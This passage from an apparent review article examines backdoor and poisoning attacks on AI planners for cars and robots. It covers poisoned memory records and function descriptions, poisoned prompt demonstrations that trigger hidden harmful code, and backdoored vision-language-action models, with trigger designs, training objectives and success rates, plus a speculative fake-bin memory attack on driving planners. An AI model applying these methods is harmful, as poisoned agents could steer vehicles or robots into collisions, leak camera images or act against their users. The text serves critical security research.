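A contrastive retriever is trained on pairs of texts that do or don't belong together, while an end-to-end retriever is trained alongside the language model that uses its results. The choice of retriever made little difference here, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points in all four cases.

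The abstract of *AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate of more than 80%, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* repeats that figure. The paper's detailed results show that this is the success rate for retrieval, which averaged 81.2% across the driving agent and two others. Chen and colleagues report an average end-to-end success rate of about 63%.

The final effect is also a loose measure of what the attacker achieved. For LLaMA-3, the planner decided to stop in about three quarters of triggered trials, but the path deviated in fewer than 60%. Some of those stops may have been correct, and in other trials the part of the system that draws the path may not have followed the decision. When Chen and colleagues used a phrase from GCG, a jailbreaking method, on the GPT-3.5 planner with the contrastive retriever, 37.8% of paths deviated, but full retrieval followed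 by a decision to stop occurred in only about 14% of trials. In at least 23% of trials, therefore, the path deviated for another reason, such as a partly poisoned set of records or an ordinary planning error. The study doesn't report how often paths deviate without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the 55% to 60% in the table the poisoned records caused. It also doesn't report collisions for the driving agent, although it gives a collision as an example of a final effect.

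Optimising the phrase improved retrieval. On the first system in the table, the optimised phrase led to full retrieval in 80.0% of trials, compared with 43.2% for a rare phrase chosen by the *BadChain* method. The rate fell to 57.4% without the optimisation term that pushes queries away from ordinary records, and to 63.0% without the term that keeps the queries together. Inserting three random letters into the phrase lowered retrieval to 46.9%, while adding a word lowered it only to 78.4%.

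An attacker may not know which retriever the victim uses, so Chen and colleagues optimised the phrase on one retriever and tested it on others. The retrievers were five open models and a commercial one from OpenAI whose weights they could not inspect. The phrases generally transferred well, especially between retrievers trained in similar ways. They explain that the same phrases tend to be unusual for retrievers trained on similar data. But they trained the retrievers for Agent-Driver on its published data, so a phrase might transfer less well to a company's retriever trained on private recordings.

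A bigger obstacle is that the phrase has to be in the planner's query while the car is driving. Word triggers have the same problem. The retrieval attack of Jiao and colleagues avoids it, but requires the attacker to supply the language model as well, whereas the attack in *AgentPoison* can work without changing the victim's model.

### Poisoned function descriptions

*FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) attacks the function library of driving systems that divide the work among several language-model agents. In Long and Li's version of the first system, Agent-Driver, a perception agent calls functions to get information about nearby objects. Its results go to memory, reasoning and planning agents, which rely on them to produce a path. All four agents are fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. The second system, AgentThink, was originally a single vision-language model, which they rebuilt as a chain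 of agents that alternate between reasoning and calling functions.

The attacker adds a malicious function to the library or rewrites the description of an existing one. The description includes an example call in the system's own format. A language model that reads the list of functions tends to copy the example, because it learned in training to imitate correctly formatted calls. The malicious function then returns false information, for instance that there are no obstacles, and the other agents treat it as a sensor reading. The attacker doesn't alter the model's weights, its instructions or the driver's requests.

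The two-condition analysis applies here with a function call in place of retrieval. In the Agent-Driver test, the agent called a function with a normal description 18.3% of the time. A misleading claim in the description raised this to 34.5%, and an example call raised it to 98%. The attack success rate rose from 15.5% to 32.8% and then to 86.3%. So the format of the description influenced the agent's choice far more than its meaning did.

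Long and Li used recorded nuScenes scenes and compared each planned path with the human driver's path. They counted an attack as successful if the planned path collided with an object or deviated from the human path by more than a set distance at any moment. The table includes their own test of *AgentPoison* on Agent-Driver.

| System | Attack | Average deviation | Planned collisions | Success, 3 m threshold | Success, 6 m threshold |
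|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | None | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| Agent-Driver | *AgentPoison* | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |
| Agent-Driver | *FuncPoison* | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| AgentThink | None | 1.57 m | 0.31% | 16.3% | 2.4% |
| AgentThink | *FuncPoison* | 9.86 m | 3.57% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

The 6-metre threshold is the better measure, because the 3-metre one also counts about one in six paths from an untouched system as successes. The effect is still large at 6 metres. A path that stayed still while the human driver travelled at roughly 20 km/h would deviate from the driver's by about 10 metres on average over three seconds. But fewer than 5% of the planned paths hit anything, so "success" in this table usually means a badly wrong path rather than a crash. A sudden stop might also cause a rear-end collision on a real road without registering as one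 in this test, because recorded traffic can't react to the car.

False information caused more deviations of a few metres when it went straight from perception to planning, but more very large deviations when it passed through the memory and reasoning agents first. These indirect attacks still succeeded in about 30% to 40% of cases at thresholds above 20 metres, while the direct attack's success rate fell sharply beyond 10 metres. Long and Li suggest that the intermediate agents reinterpret the false reading and build on it.

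*FuncPoison* needs no trigger while the car is driving, because the false description influences the agent every time it consults the library. Under the definition used so far, the attack is permanent sabotage rather than a backdoor, since it isn't designed to preserve clean performance. A developer who repeated an ordinary test after the library changed would see the average deviation rise from 1.5 to 10.5 metres. An attacker could turn *FuncPoison* into a backdoor by writing a function that returns correct readings until a particular object appears, but Long and Li didn't test this.

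They also argue that poisoning a memory usually takes many records, which makes the attack harder to carry out and the records easier to filter. The 20 records that Chen and colleagues added to a store of 23,000 don't support that. A stronger reason to attack the function library is that a developer may import it from someone else, while the memory usually comes from the developer's own recordings.

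### Who can write to a memory

All three attacks assume that the attacker can write to a store. Chen and colleagues justify this by pointing to memories hosted by outside companies and to knowledge bases built from public sources such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. The justification is reasonable for an agent that answers questions, but it fits a driving memory less well, because records of driving events, such as braking behind a lorry, don't come from sources like Wikipedia.

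Later work on software agents shows that an attacker may not need direct access to the database. Many agents decide what to remember, so anyone who can influence an agent's input may be able to get a record stored. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes MINJA, an attack that plants records using only ordinary queries. The *Hidden in Memory* attack uses outside documents that the agent reads. *InjecMEM* (2026) needs a single interaction. One part of its planted text is designed to get the text retrieved and another to control the answer, much like the scene and the phrase in the driving attack. *MemPoison* (2026) also works through ordinary interaction and gets past the filters that some agents use to decide what to store.

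*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) plants records that look like the agent's own past successes. The target was a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, and a small number of poisoned records made up a large share of what it retrieved for ordinary tasks. Planners that learn from experience, such as DiLu, also retrieve past cases to guide new decisions, so a poisoned driving record could naturally take the form of a false success.

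These attacks have to meet a further condition, because the system must choose to store the record in the first place. If $W$ is the event that it does, then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(W)\;\Pr(R \mid W,\,q+t)\;\Pr(a^* \mid R,\,q+t)$$

The first factor can be well below one. *ShadowMerge* (2026) attacks memories that store facts as a graph, in which links connect people, objects and places. Stating the attacker's claim in a conversation fails because the software doesn't turn the statement into a stable link attached to the right object. The attacker has to word the claim so that the software stores it as such a link. If several users share one memory, a link written during one user's session can affect the answer to another user's question.

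*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory poisoning on two software agents and measured an average success rate of 50.46%. Agents that wrote to and read from their memories more freely were easier to attack. A common weakness was that the agents retrieved stored entries without checking where they came from.

Robots are starting to use memories of this kind. *EmbodiedLGR* (2026) describes a physical robot that builds a graph of the objects it sees and their locations, and stores written descriptions of the scenes. Its models and memory run locally, so an outsider couldn't poison it through a hosted database, but anyone who can rearrange the room can partly influence what it stores. In *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026), a two-armed robot threw away a drinks can, then used its memory to find a piece of fruit that had been next to the can. People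 labelled the objects in that robot's map by hand, so whoever does the labelling can also write to its memory. Both papers are about making memory useful, and neither tests an attack.

The claim that poisoned memories endanger robots therefore still rests mostly on argument. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), an analysis of how attacks could move through a robot's software, notes that malicious text in the session memory could affect later plans each time the system retrieves it, without further access by the attacker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, likewise predicts that persistent poisoning will cause repeated unsafe actions, but the physical-task test it cites, *AgentPoison*, used recorded driving data. Another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), adds that automatic summaries may preserve a malicious record in condensed form and that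 research on who may write to these memories lags behind their adoption. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measures how much a poisoned observation affects later tasks across different memory systems, but in software agents rather than robots.

An attacker without access to the software might be able to poison the memory of a planner like DiLu, which stores decisions from drives that ended safely, but this is untested. The attacker could put a light, hollow object that looks like a grey bin in the road and wait for a car to drive through it unharmed. The system might then save the decision to keep going as a success and retrieve it when a car meets a solid bin. If a fleet shared one memory, every car in it could retrieve that record. For the attack to work, the planner would first have to drive into something that looks like a bin.

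## Poisoned demonstrations for planners that write code

In a contextual backdoor, the attacker poisons the demonstrations in a planner's prompt. The unmodified model then writes programs that look correct but contain a defect that takes effect only when the robot's camera detects a particular object. Liu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2024 and tested it mainly on GPT-3.5, but also on Davinci-002 and an early Gemini model.

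Xiang and colleagues had already poisoned demonstrations in *BadChain*. *AKRASIA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that write software, lists BadCodePrompt (2025) as an adaptation of such attacks to code generation. The contextual attack goes further because a robot runs the faulty program. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, classifies the contextual attack as a backdoor with one trigger in the text and another in the robot's view.

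### Two triggers

In one example, a user tells a car to go forward slowly and stop before the bus. The model writes a short loop that calls a slow-driving function until the camera finds a bus, and then stops the car. The program correctly implements the request, but the attacker supplied the slow-driving function, and the user can't see its code. The function drives the car slowly and also checks the camera image for a dog. If it finds one, it turns the car towards the dog and raises the speed setting 200-fold.

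The first trigger is the word "slowly", which leads the model to put the function into the program. The second is the dog, which makes the function do harm. If the user leaves out the word, the model normally writes a program without the function, so the dog has no effect. If the user says the word but no dog appears, the car drives slowly, as requested.

Let $w$ be a request with a trigger word, $C$ the event that the program calls the hidden function, $o$ the presence of the object and $H$ the harm. Then, in simplified form,

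$$\Pr(H \mid w,o) = \Pr(C \mid w)\;\Pr(H \mid C,\,o)$$

The language model determines only the first factor. The second depends on the camera, the object detector and a few lines of ordinary code.

Liu and colleagues chose groups of common words with related meanings, such as "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" for vehicles and "put", "give" and "set" for a household robot. People use these words anyway, so the attacker doesn't need access to the request, whereas an attacker using a rare phrase would. The words don't have to match exactly. On a small vehicle, the attack succeeded in 75% of trials with "tardily" and 85% with "slower", neither of which appeared in the poisoned examples. With misspellings such as "sloly", it succeeded in an average of 83%. But a word like "put" occurs in many household requests, so the defect would end up in many programs, and the attacker would have to rely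 on the object being rare.

Recognising the object is easier here than in the attacks on driving models, which had to learn what a football looks like. The hidden function only checks whether an existing detector has found an object of a given kind. When Liu and colleagues used five different pictures of kites as triggers, the attack succeeded 86.9% of the time on average.

### One model rewrites the examples and another judges them

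The attacker starts with a pool of requests paired with programs and adds a trigger word and a call to the hidden function to some of the pairs. To make the target model copy this pattern reliably, Liu and colleagues had other language models improve the wording over 20 rounds.

In each round, the target model receives eight examples, either poisoned or clean, and writes a program for a test request. A second model, the judge, scores the result. One modifier model then rewrites the examples to earn a better score, and another rewrites the judge's instructions to make it more discerning. In this competition, $P_G$ is the prompt with the examples, $P_D$ the judge's prompt, $F$ the target model, and $D$ the judge's score between 0 and 1:

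$$\min_{P_G}\,\max_{P_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(P_D,x,y)+\log\big(1-D(P_D,x,F(P_G,x))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request and $y$ its reference program. The second term falls when the judge gives the target's program a high score, so the first modifier tries to lower that term. The other modifier tries to raise the whole expression by making the judge better at telling reference programs from the target's output. Generative adversarial networks use the same principle to train two neural networks against each other, but here no weights change. The modifiers read the results, point out wording that seems unnatural, propose replacements and explain why these should help. They don't change the programs in the examples, to avoid adding bugs the attacker didn't intend.

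Liu and colleagues tested parts of the procedure separately on a task in which the model writes programs to compare two pictures. The full method succeeded 90.5% of the time. The rate was 78.4% without the step-by-step reasoning, and 24.8% with the reasoning but no competition. Eight randomly chosen examples with no optimisation succeeded 20.6% of the time. The competition accounts for most of the improvement in this test.

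ICLAttack, an earlier method that inserts a trigger phrase at random places in the examples, also reached a high success rate on the same task (67.2%) without careful wording. But it led the model to write defective programs for 56.0% of requests that didn't contain the phrase, compared with 9.5% for the full method. Careful wording seems to matter at least as much for keeping the defect out of other programs as for getting it into the intended ones.

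### Five kinds of harm

The hidden code can do anything the robot's software allows. Liu and colleagues describe five kinds of harm and tested each of them.

| Harm | What the hidden code did | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious action | Drove at an object, threw something away or edited the wrong part of a picture | 80% to 100%, depending on the test |
| Slowed operation | Ran an image generator in the background during a picture-editing task | 85.6% |
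| Shutdown | Disabled the motors of a small vehicle | 82% of 60 trials |
| Biased output | Selected only the white people when a user asked to colour the important people in a photograph | 80% of 10 trials |
| Privacy loss | Saved camera images that contained faces and sent them to the attacker | 90% |

The slowdown attack raised the average time for an image edit from 3.1 to 12.3 seconds and increased computation 23-fold. A nine-second delay is merely annoying in a picture editor, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the attack on a moving vehicle. The privacy attack may be the hardest of the five for a user to notice because the robot keeps doing its job. Its visual trigger is a human face, which a household robot would see many times a day.

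### Results in simulation

The main simulated tests use malicious actions. In ProgPrompt, a language model writes programs for a character in the VirtualHome simulator, and the attack succeeds if the character throws away a blue mobile phone lying on a coffee table. VoxPoser controls a simulated robot arm with programs that map where the gripper should and shouldn't go, and the attack makes the arm touch the wrong object. The other four tests use Visual Programming, in which the model writes programs that answer questions about pictures or edit them. In these tests, the attack succeeds if the program answers "dog" or changes the part of the picture that shows a dog.

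In this study, false activation is the share of requests without a trigger word for which the model still writes the defective program. Such a program is harmless unless the object is also present.

| Test | Clean performance, no attack | Clean performance, with backdoor | Attack success | False activation | ICLAttack, success / false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, household tasks | 18% | 16% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 62.5% / 40.0% |
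| VoxPoser, robot arm | 66.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| Comparing two pictures | 62.4% | 61.9% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 67.2% / 56.0% |
| Questions about a picture | 50.5% | 48.8% | 86.6% | 7.1% | 70.1% / 24.9% |
| Editing a picture | 66.4% | 63.0% | 87.0% | 10.9% | 53.0% / 37.1% |
| Tagging objects in a picture | 77.6% | 76.8% | 92.5% | 9.4% | 68.3% / 59.8% |

The poisoned examples lowered clean performance by at most 3.4 percentage points, so a customer would struggle to notice the backdoor by counting completed tasks. But the ProgPrompt figure is weak evidence, because a robot that finishes only 18% of its chores has little performance to lose. The attack succeeded far more often because the model only had to add a call to one function, which carried out the rest of the attack.

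All of these tests targeted GPT-3.5. On the picture-comparison task, Gemini had a higher success rate, 94.3%, but also a false activation rate of 19.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Gemini learns more readily from examples and so applied the poisoned pattern too widely. If so, models that are better at learning from their prompts may be more vulnerable to this attack, but their backdoors may also be easier to notice.

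### Trials on two vehicles

Liu and colleagues drove a JetBot, a small educational robot with a camera, around an indoor model road at about 1 km/h. GPT-3.5 wrote the robot's programs. The trigger object was a picture of a dog in a helmet, which they placed outside the lanes. They ran each of the three driving tasks 20 times with the picture and 20 times without it.

Without the picture, JetBot left its lane in 20% of lane-keeping trials, hit the vehicle in front in 25% of following trials and failed to park in 25% of parking trials. With the picture, the attack succeeded in 100%, 90% and 95% of trials, respectively. Some of those successes may have been ordinary failures, so a cautious estimate of the attack's effect is the difference between the two rates, which is 80, 65 and 70 percentage points for the three tasks.

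The trials without the picture used the same instructions, including the trigger words, so the programs probably called the hidden function in those trials too. The function is unlikely to have caused any of the failures by itself, because JetBot also failed in about 23% of a separate set of lane-keeping trials in which the instruction had no trigger word.

The larger vehicle was a full-size drive-by-wire chassis running a test version of a commercial driving system in an enclosed area. A person told it to go straight slowly and stop behind a box, and GPT-3.5 turned the instruction into calls to the chassis's driving and braking functions. The vehicle hit the cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 trials with an A4-sized picture of the dog nearby, and stopped correctly in all 10 trials without it. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

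In the recorded camera data, the system recognised the dog in eight of the ten attack trials. Liu and colleagues attribute the two misses to the distance and angle of the camera. Recognition, not the language model, seems to have limited the success rate. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake in the last half second, evidently through some protection of its own, but this was too late to override the program.

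This is stronger evidence of physical danger than the attacks on recorded driving data, because the vehicle really moved and hit something. But the vehicle was running a program that a language model had written from a spoken-style command, and the program had direct access to the brakes. That setup is very different from the design Waymo describes.

### Who could poison half the demonstrations?

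Liu and colleagues write that an attacker needs to poison only a very small portion of the demonstrations. In their experiments, they poisoned half: 50 of the 100 examples in the simulation pool and 6 of the 12 in JetBot's prompt. They also varied the share from one example in eight to all eight. A larger share raised the success rate but also increased false activation.

Anyone who can rewrite half a prompt can probably rewrite all of it, so the most plausible attacker is the company that assembles the prompt and sells access to the planner. Liu and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could download a model, infect it and publish the infected copy. Poisoned demonstrations alone can't infect a model this way because they don't change its weights. The attacker would have to distribute the prompt with the model and hope that users kept it.

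A company that controls the prompt could also state the malicious rule openly. Obidov and colleagues did this with newer models, and it worked almost every time. The advantage of demonstrations is that they don't have to state the rule. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check prompts for backdoors. It caught every openly stated rule but missed the poisoned examples of *BadChain* in 20% of checks. In their own attack, one model refines a hidden instruction using another model's responses, much like the competition between modifier and judge. Against models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3, the attack succeeded in up to 88.7% of code generation trials and often got past the check. Automatic refinement therefore still works on recent models, although this study refined instructions instead of demonstrations and didn't involve robots.

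### What the model adds to a compromised library

The most serious objection to the contextual attack is that Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has already installed a malicious function with a harmless description in the robot's software, for example during a routine update. An attacker who can do that could put the same check for a dog into the function that moves the car forward, which every program would call whatever the user said. The attacker wouldn't need poisoned examples or trigger words, and the success rate would depend only on how often the camera recognised the dog.

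The hidden function also does the most to conceal the attack, because it keeps the harmful code out of the generated programs. Reviewers who saw only the programs approved all 20 of them, but they flagged 65% once they could read the function's code.

The language model still helps the attacker by making an existing compromise harder to find, though it doesn't give them a new way into the robot. The model calls the malicious function mainly when a request contains a trigger word, so tests with other requests would rarely run it. Malicious code in the function that moves the car forward would run in every test, and someone might notice that the function consults the camera for no apparent reason. Developers may also inspect basic driving functions more carefully than optional ones.

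It is also uncertain how much of the model's behaviour the poisoned examples caused. If a library contains a function for driving slowly, a competent model may call it when someone asks the car to go slowly, even without poisoned examples. The study has no control in which an unpoisoned model receives the same library. This problem is smaller in other tests. In the household test, the trigger words were "put", "give" and "set", while the hidden function was named after an action for entering a room. In the picture tests, colour words led to a function for interactions between people and objects. A clean model would have little reason to connect these words to these functions, so the poisoned examples probably caused the calls there.

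The attack would depend much more on the model if the model itself wrote the harmful condition. The shutdown test comes closest to this, because it used a command that already exists in JetBot's software. If the program rather than a hidden function checked for the picture, that attack needed no malicious library, but anyone who read the program could see the condition.

A model could also lead a developer to install the malicious library. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attack on assistants that look up documentation before writing code. Poisoned manuals led GPT-4o to recommend the attacker's package in 67% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 to do so in 51%. If a developer of robot software followed such a recommendation, the attacker wouldn't have to compromise an update. The study didn't involve robots, and the package would still need to contain functions that the robot's programs used.

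### Why similar attacks failed on fine-tuned planners

The results above seem to conflict with those of Jiao and colleagues, who found that *BadChain*'s poisoned demonstrations rarely worked on fine-tuned planners. Their household test is the closest comparison, because it also used VirtualHome and followed ProgPrompt's set-up. *BadChain* succeeded in 20% of trials there, compared with 82.5% for the contextual attack. It also reduced performance on clean tasks more. The robot completed only 17% of them with the poisoned examples in its prompt, compared with 40% after ordinary fine-tuning.

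Jiao and colleagues attribute the weakness to fine-tuning, and one result in the other study fits this explanation. When users added up to eight clean examples of their own to the poisoned prompt, the success rate of the contextual attack fell from 95.2% to 80.6%. Fine-tuning provides far more clean examples, although examples in training may not have the same effect as examples in a prompt.

The two attacks also differ in how much effort goes into the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues refined theirs over 20 rounds. Without this refinement, their attack succeeded 20.6% of the time on the picture-comparison task, almost the same rate as *BadChain*'s in the household setting. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks differ and ICLAttack did much better without such refinement.

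The model's part in the attack probably matters as well. In the contextual attack, the model only adds one innocent-looking call, and the hidden function then does the damage. In the household test of Jiao and colleagues, the model itself has to write the steps that put a knife on a bed. In their driving tests, it has to reason its way to a dangerous manoeuvre that contradicts its training. A model could easily comply with the first request but not the others.

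*From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026), which studies a poisoned adapter in robot-control software, suggests another reason. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, work on such adapters found that poisoning a model's structured commands is more reliable than poisoning its written reasoning, because the commands survive translation into movement. A program also goes straight to the robot's software, whereas *BadChain* changes the reasoning first and depends on the decision following from it.

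The existing results cannot distinguish between these explanations because the studies changed several things at once. A useful experiment would run both attacks on the same planner before and after fine-tuning, with the same harmful action and the same number of poisoned examples. If both attacks failed only after fine-tuning, fine-tuning would be the cause. If the contextual attack still worked, the optimised wording or the hidden function would be a better explanation.

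Studies of newer coding agents, which write and run software for a user, show a similar gap between poisoned examples and poisoned training. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious code examples in documentation succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, with models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of up to 96.2% for backdoors planted in coding agents through fine-tuning. The two studies had different targets and measures, so the size of the gap means little. The attacks in the first study also required agents to do things that safety training is meant to prevent, such as sending private data to a stranger. A call to a slow-driving function doesn't look suspicious in this way, so these rates don't show that newer models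 would resist the contextual attack.

### How newer robots use generated code

The robots that Liu and colleagues attacked ran one program from start to finish. Newer systems often split the work between several agents. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, a programming agent writes tools for the robot, such as one that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. The system tests these tools and freezes the versions that pass. An execution agent then chooses a tool, looks at the result and chooses again. Across five simulated tasks and four models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 18% when the models controlled each movement directly. With the same tools, two of the models succeeded in 56% of trials when they decided what to do next after each step, but in only 24% when they wrote the whole program beforehand.

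Developers thus have a practical reason to abandon the design that the contextual attack exploits. The execution agent can see the result of a strange action before it picks the next tool. This limits a malicious program that needs many steps, but a defect inside a single tool could make the robot throw away a phone before the agent chooses again. The system also checks each planned path against the robot's physical limits and surroundings, which might prevent a collision but would still allow a path that ends at a rubbish bin.

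The split may also make the effect of a poisoned example last longer. In the original attack, the model writes a new program for each request, so the examples have to mislead it every time. If they misled a programming agent once, the defective tool could pass its tests, and the robot would keep using the frozen version. The tests measure whether the tool completes its task, so they would miss a defect triggered by a blue phone unless a test scene happened to contain one.

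A hidden defect can do more damage when robots share tools. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes HexaShell, which gives every task and robot the same 14 general tools because code refined for one benchmark tends to fit that benchmark too closely. A defect in one of the 14 would reach all of those robots. Fu and colleagues point out that ready-made functions also make it hard to tell how much of a robot's success is due to the model. An investigator would face the same difficulty after an accident when trying to establish whether the model wrote a bad program or called a bad function. None of these papers tests a backdoor, so it is unknown how well the contextual attack would work on such systems.

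## Backdoors in models that output robot actions directly

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot arm's movements as numbers. Unlike a planner that writes code, it does not produce a program that someone can read before the robot moves.

For a typical arm, each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and gives each step its own token, so it outputs movements the way a language model outputs words. π0 instead generates a short stretch of continuous motion. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they form a smooth trajectory, a method called flow matching. Its successor π0.5 also uses flow matching, while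 a variant called π0-fast outputs tokens.

Developers fine-tune these models on recordings of successful tasks, so the attacker poisons recordings rather than text. The attacker doesn't have to write false reasoning, but also can't use written reasoning to make a trigger selective, because these models write none. Jiao and colleagues made their scene trigger selective by having the planner write down whether the scene fitted the rule.

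Backdoors are harder to detect by inspection in models that output robot actions directly than in planners that write text or code. If a gripper closes 5 cm short of a bottle, there is no sentence or line of code to show whether the model misjudged the distance or a backdoor caused the miss. Checking the training data means watching recordings. If five of 500 recordings were poisoned, someone who watched 50 chosen at random would have about a 59% chance of seeing none of the five.

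### Three levels of control

An attacker's least demanding goal is to make the robot fail the user's task, no matter how. A more demanding goal is to cause a specific failure, such as releasing a cup in the wrong place. The most demanding is to make the robot perform a task of the attacker's choosing through a long sequence of actions, such as picking up a different object and putting it somewhere else.

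Let $\xi$ be the path the robot follows when the trigger is present. If $U$ contains the paths that complete the user's task, $K$ those that show the chosen fault and $V$ those that complete the attacker's task, the three success rates are

$$\Pr(\xi \notin U),\qquad \Pr(\xi \in K),\qquad \Pr(\xi \in V)$$

A backdoor can make a robot fail the user's task far more often than it makes the robot complete the attacker's. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured both rates for GoBA, a 2025 attack that uses a physical object to redirect the robot to another goal. In one set of tests, the user's task failed in 94.2% of triggered runs, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

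A rate that counts any failure also needs a baseline. Huang and colleagues showed the trigger object to an OpenVLA model with no backdoor, and it failed 56% of the long tasks. If an attack raised that rate to 96%, the backdoor would account for at most about 40 percentage points.

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark. Its Spatial, Object and Goal suites each have ten tasks, as does a harder suite of longer tasks called LIBERO-10 or Long. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reran earlier attacks in LIBERO and added a new one, BackdoorVLA. The table places the main methods on the scale.

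| Method | Trigger | Level of control | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, rerun by Li and colleagues | Pixel patch or red mug | Any failure | The user's task failed |
| *FlowHijack* | Upturned cup or background object | Aims at a chosen movement, measures any failure | The user's task failed |
| TrapVLA, by Liu and colleagues | Ordinary opening phrase | Chosen failure | The gripper opened or closed near the chosen wrong place |
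| Combined trigger, in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* | Robot pose and image pattern | Chosen failure | The first predicted movement was close to the attacker's |
| BackdoorVLA, by Li and colleagues | Object and phrase | Chosen task | The robot carried out the attacker's sequence |
| Method of Huang and colleagues | Specially designed object | Chosen task | The object came to rest where the attacker wanted it |

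### Any failure

BadVLA (2025) was an early attack on these models. *FlowHijack* describes it as having two stages. The attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images and text, so that an image with the trigger gets a very different internal representation from the same image without it. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the part that produces movements on clean data. The second part never learns to handle the trigger's representation, so the robot fails when the trigger appears, but the attacker doesn't choose how it fails.

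Li and colleagues found that BadVLA made OpenVLA, π0-fast and SpatialVLA fail in an average of 98% to 100% of triggered runs, depending on the model and trigger. Huang and colleagues measured lower averages, from 66.7% on π0.5 to 91.2% on OpenVLA.

*FlowHijack* tested subtler triggers on π0, such as an upside-down cup. An adapted BadVLA caused failure in only 11.2% of triggered runs on the Goal suite and 13.4% on Spatial. The paper attributes these low rates to good image models learning to represent upright and upturned cups almost identically, which hinders an attack that has to separate those representations.

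*FlowHijack* therefore targets the way π0 generates motion. Let $\varepsilon$ be the random starting numbers and $A$ the correct movement. Flow matching connects them with a straight line,

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures progress in generating the movement, not time on the robot's clock. The model learns the velocity along this line, $A-\varepsilon$. When the trigger is present, the attacker trains it to head for a malicious movement $A^*$ instead, with velocity $A^*-\varepsilon$, but only while $\tau$ is below 0.4. In one version $A^*$ is a fixed pose. In the other it is the correct movement plus a small constant offset, so that the gripper just misses the object.

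The paper argues that the early error grows by itself over the rest of the process, but a simple case casts doubt on this. If the clean model has a single correct movement $A$, its velocity at any point $x$ is $(A-x)/(1-\tau)$. Suppose the backdoor steers towards $A^*$ until $\tau=0.4$ and the clean velocity then takes over. That velocity leads to $A$ from any point, so the error would shrink to zero. The attack probably works because the model keeps moving towards $A^*$ after 0.4, since its training doesn't cover inputs with the trigger at that stage. The results fit this explanation better. Attack success was 23.9% when the malicious training stopped at 0.1, 57.4% when it stopped at 0.2, and 100% only when it stopped at 0.4.

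With the upturned cup and the constant offset, the user's task failed in 100% of triggered runs on Goal, 91.1% on Spatial, 73.1% on Object and 64.4% on LIBERO-10, where the original model already failed 14.8% of the time. The attacker poisoned five of the 50 recordings for each task. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's success rate stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original's. Nearly all the attack rates are multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 triggered runs per test.

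In the most convincing test, on the Goal suite, the robot failed in nearly every run when the cup was upside down, but in only about 10% when it stood upright or lay on its side. The backdoor therefore responds to the cup's orientation, not just its presence.

*FlowHijack* also trains the malicious motion to keep a normal speed. Without this training, the arm's speed changed abruptly, which a simple monitor could detect. With it, the speed curve closely matched that of normal motion in the one task shown. The units look wrong, since the normal curve peaks at 6 to 7 metres a second, implausibly fast for a tabletop arm, but the comparison between the curves may still hold.

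The paper also describes trials on a real robot arm but gives no success rates for them. In one trial, a white bag in the background made the gripper miss an ink bottle.

### A chosen failure

The four failures in TrapVLA are closing the gripper too early, grasping to one side of the object, opening too early and releasing in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues define each failure by an offset $\Delta$ from the correct position. If $e$ is the gripper's position when it first closes (or, for the two release failures, first opens) and $e_{\text{target}}$ is the correct position, the attack succeeds when

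$$\lVert (e - e_{\text{target}}) - \Delta \rVert_1 < 0.03$$

The tolerance is presumably in metres, so the three coordinate errors must add up to less than 3 cm. This test is much stricter than counting any failure, although it doesn't check whether the user's task failed.

Attackers have difficulty teaching a model a specific failure because the failure takes up so little of a recording. In one example, Liu and colleagues changed only 23 movements, but the instruction contained the trigger phrase throughout the recording. The phrase makes no difference to the correct movement in the rest of the recording, so the model can easily learn to ignore it.

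Their remedy compares pairs of training examples. Each pair shows the same moment of the same task, with and without the phrase. Let $\Delta\hat a$ be the difference between the model's two predicted movements and $\Delta a$ the difference the attacker wants. The extra training term is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\,\lVert \Delta a - \Delta \hat a \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{S^c}\,\max\big(\lVert \Delta \hat a \rVert_1 - \epsilon,\,0\big)$$

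where $S$ contains the moments at which the failure happens and $S^c$ all the others. The first part teaches the model exactly how the phrase should change the movement. The second penalises any change larger than a small tolerance $\epsilon$ during the rest of the task. *BEAT* uses a similar pairing for a household robot, with and without the trigger object.

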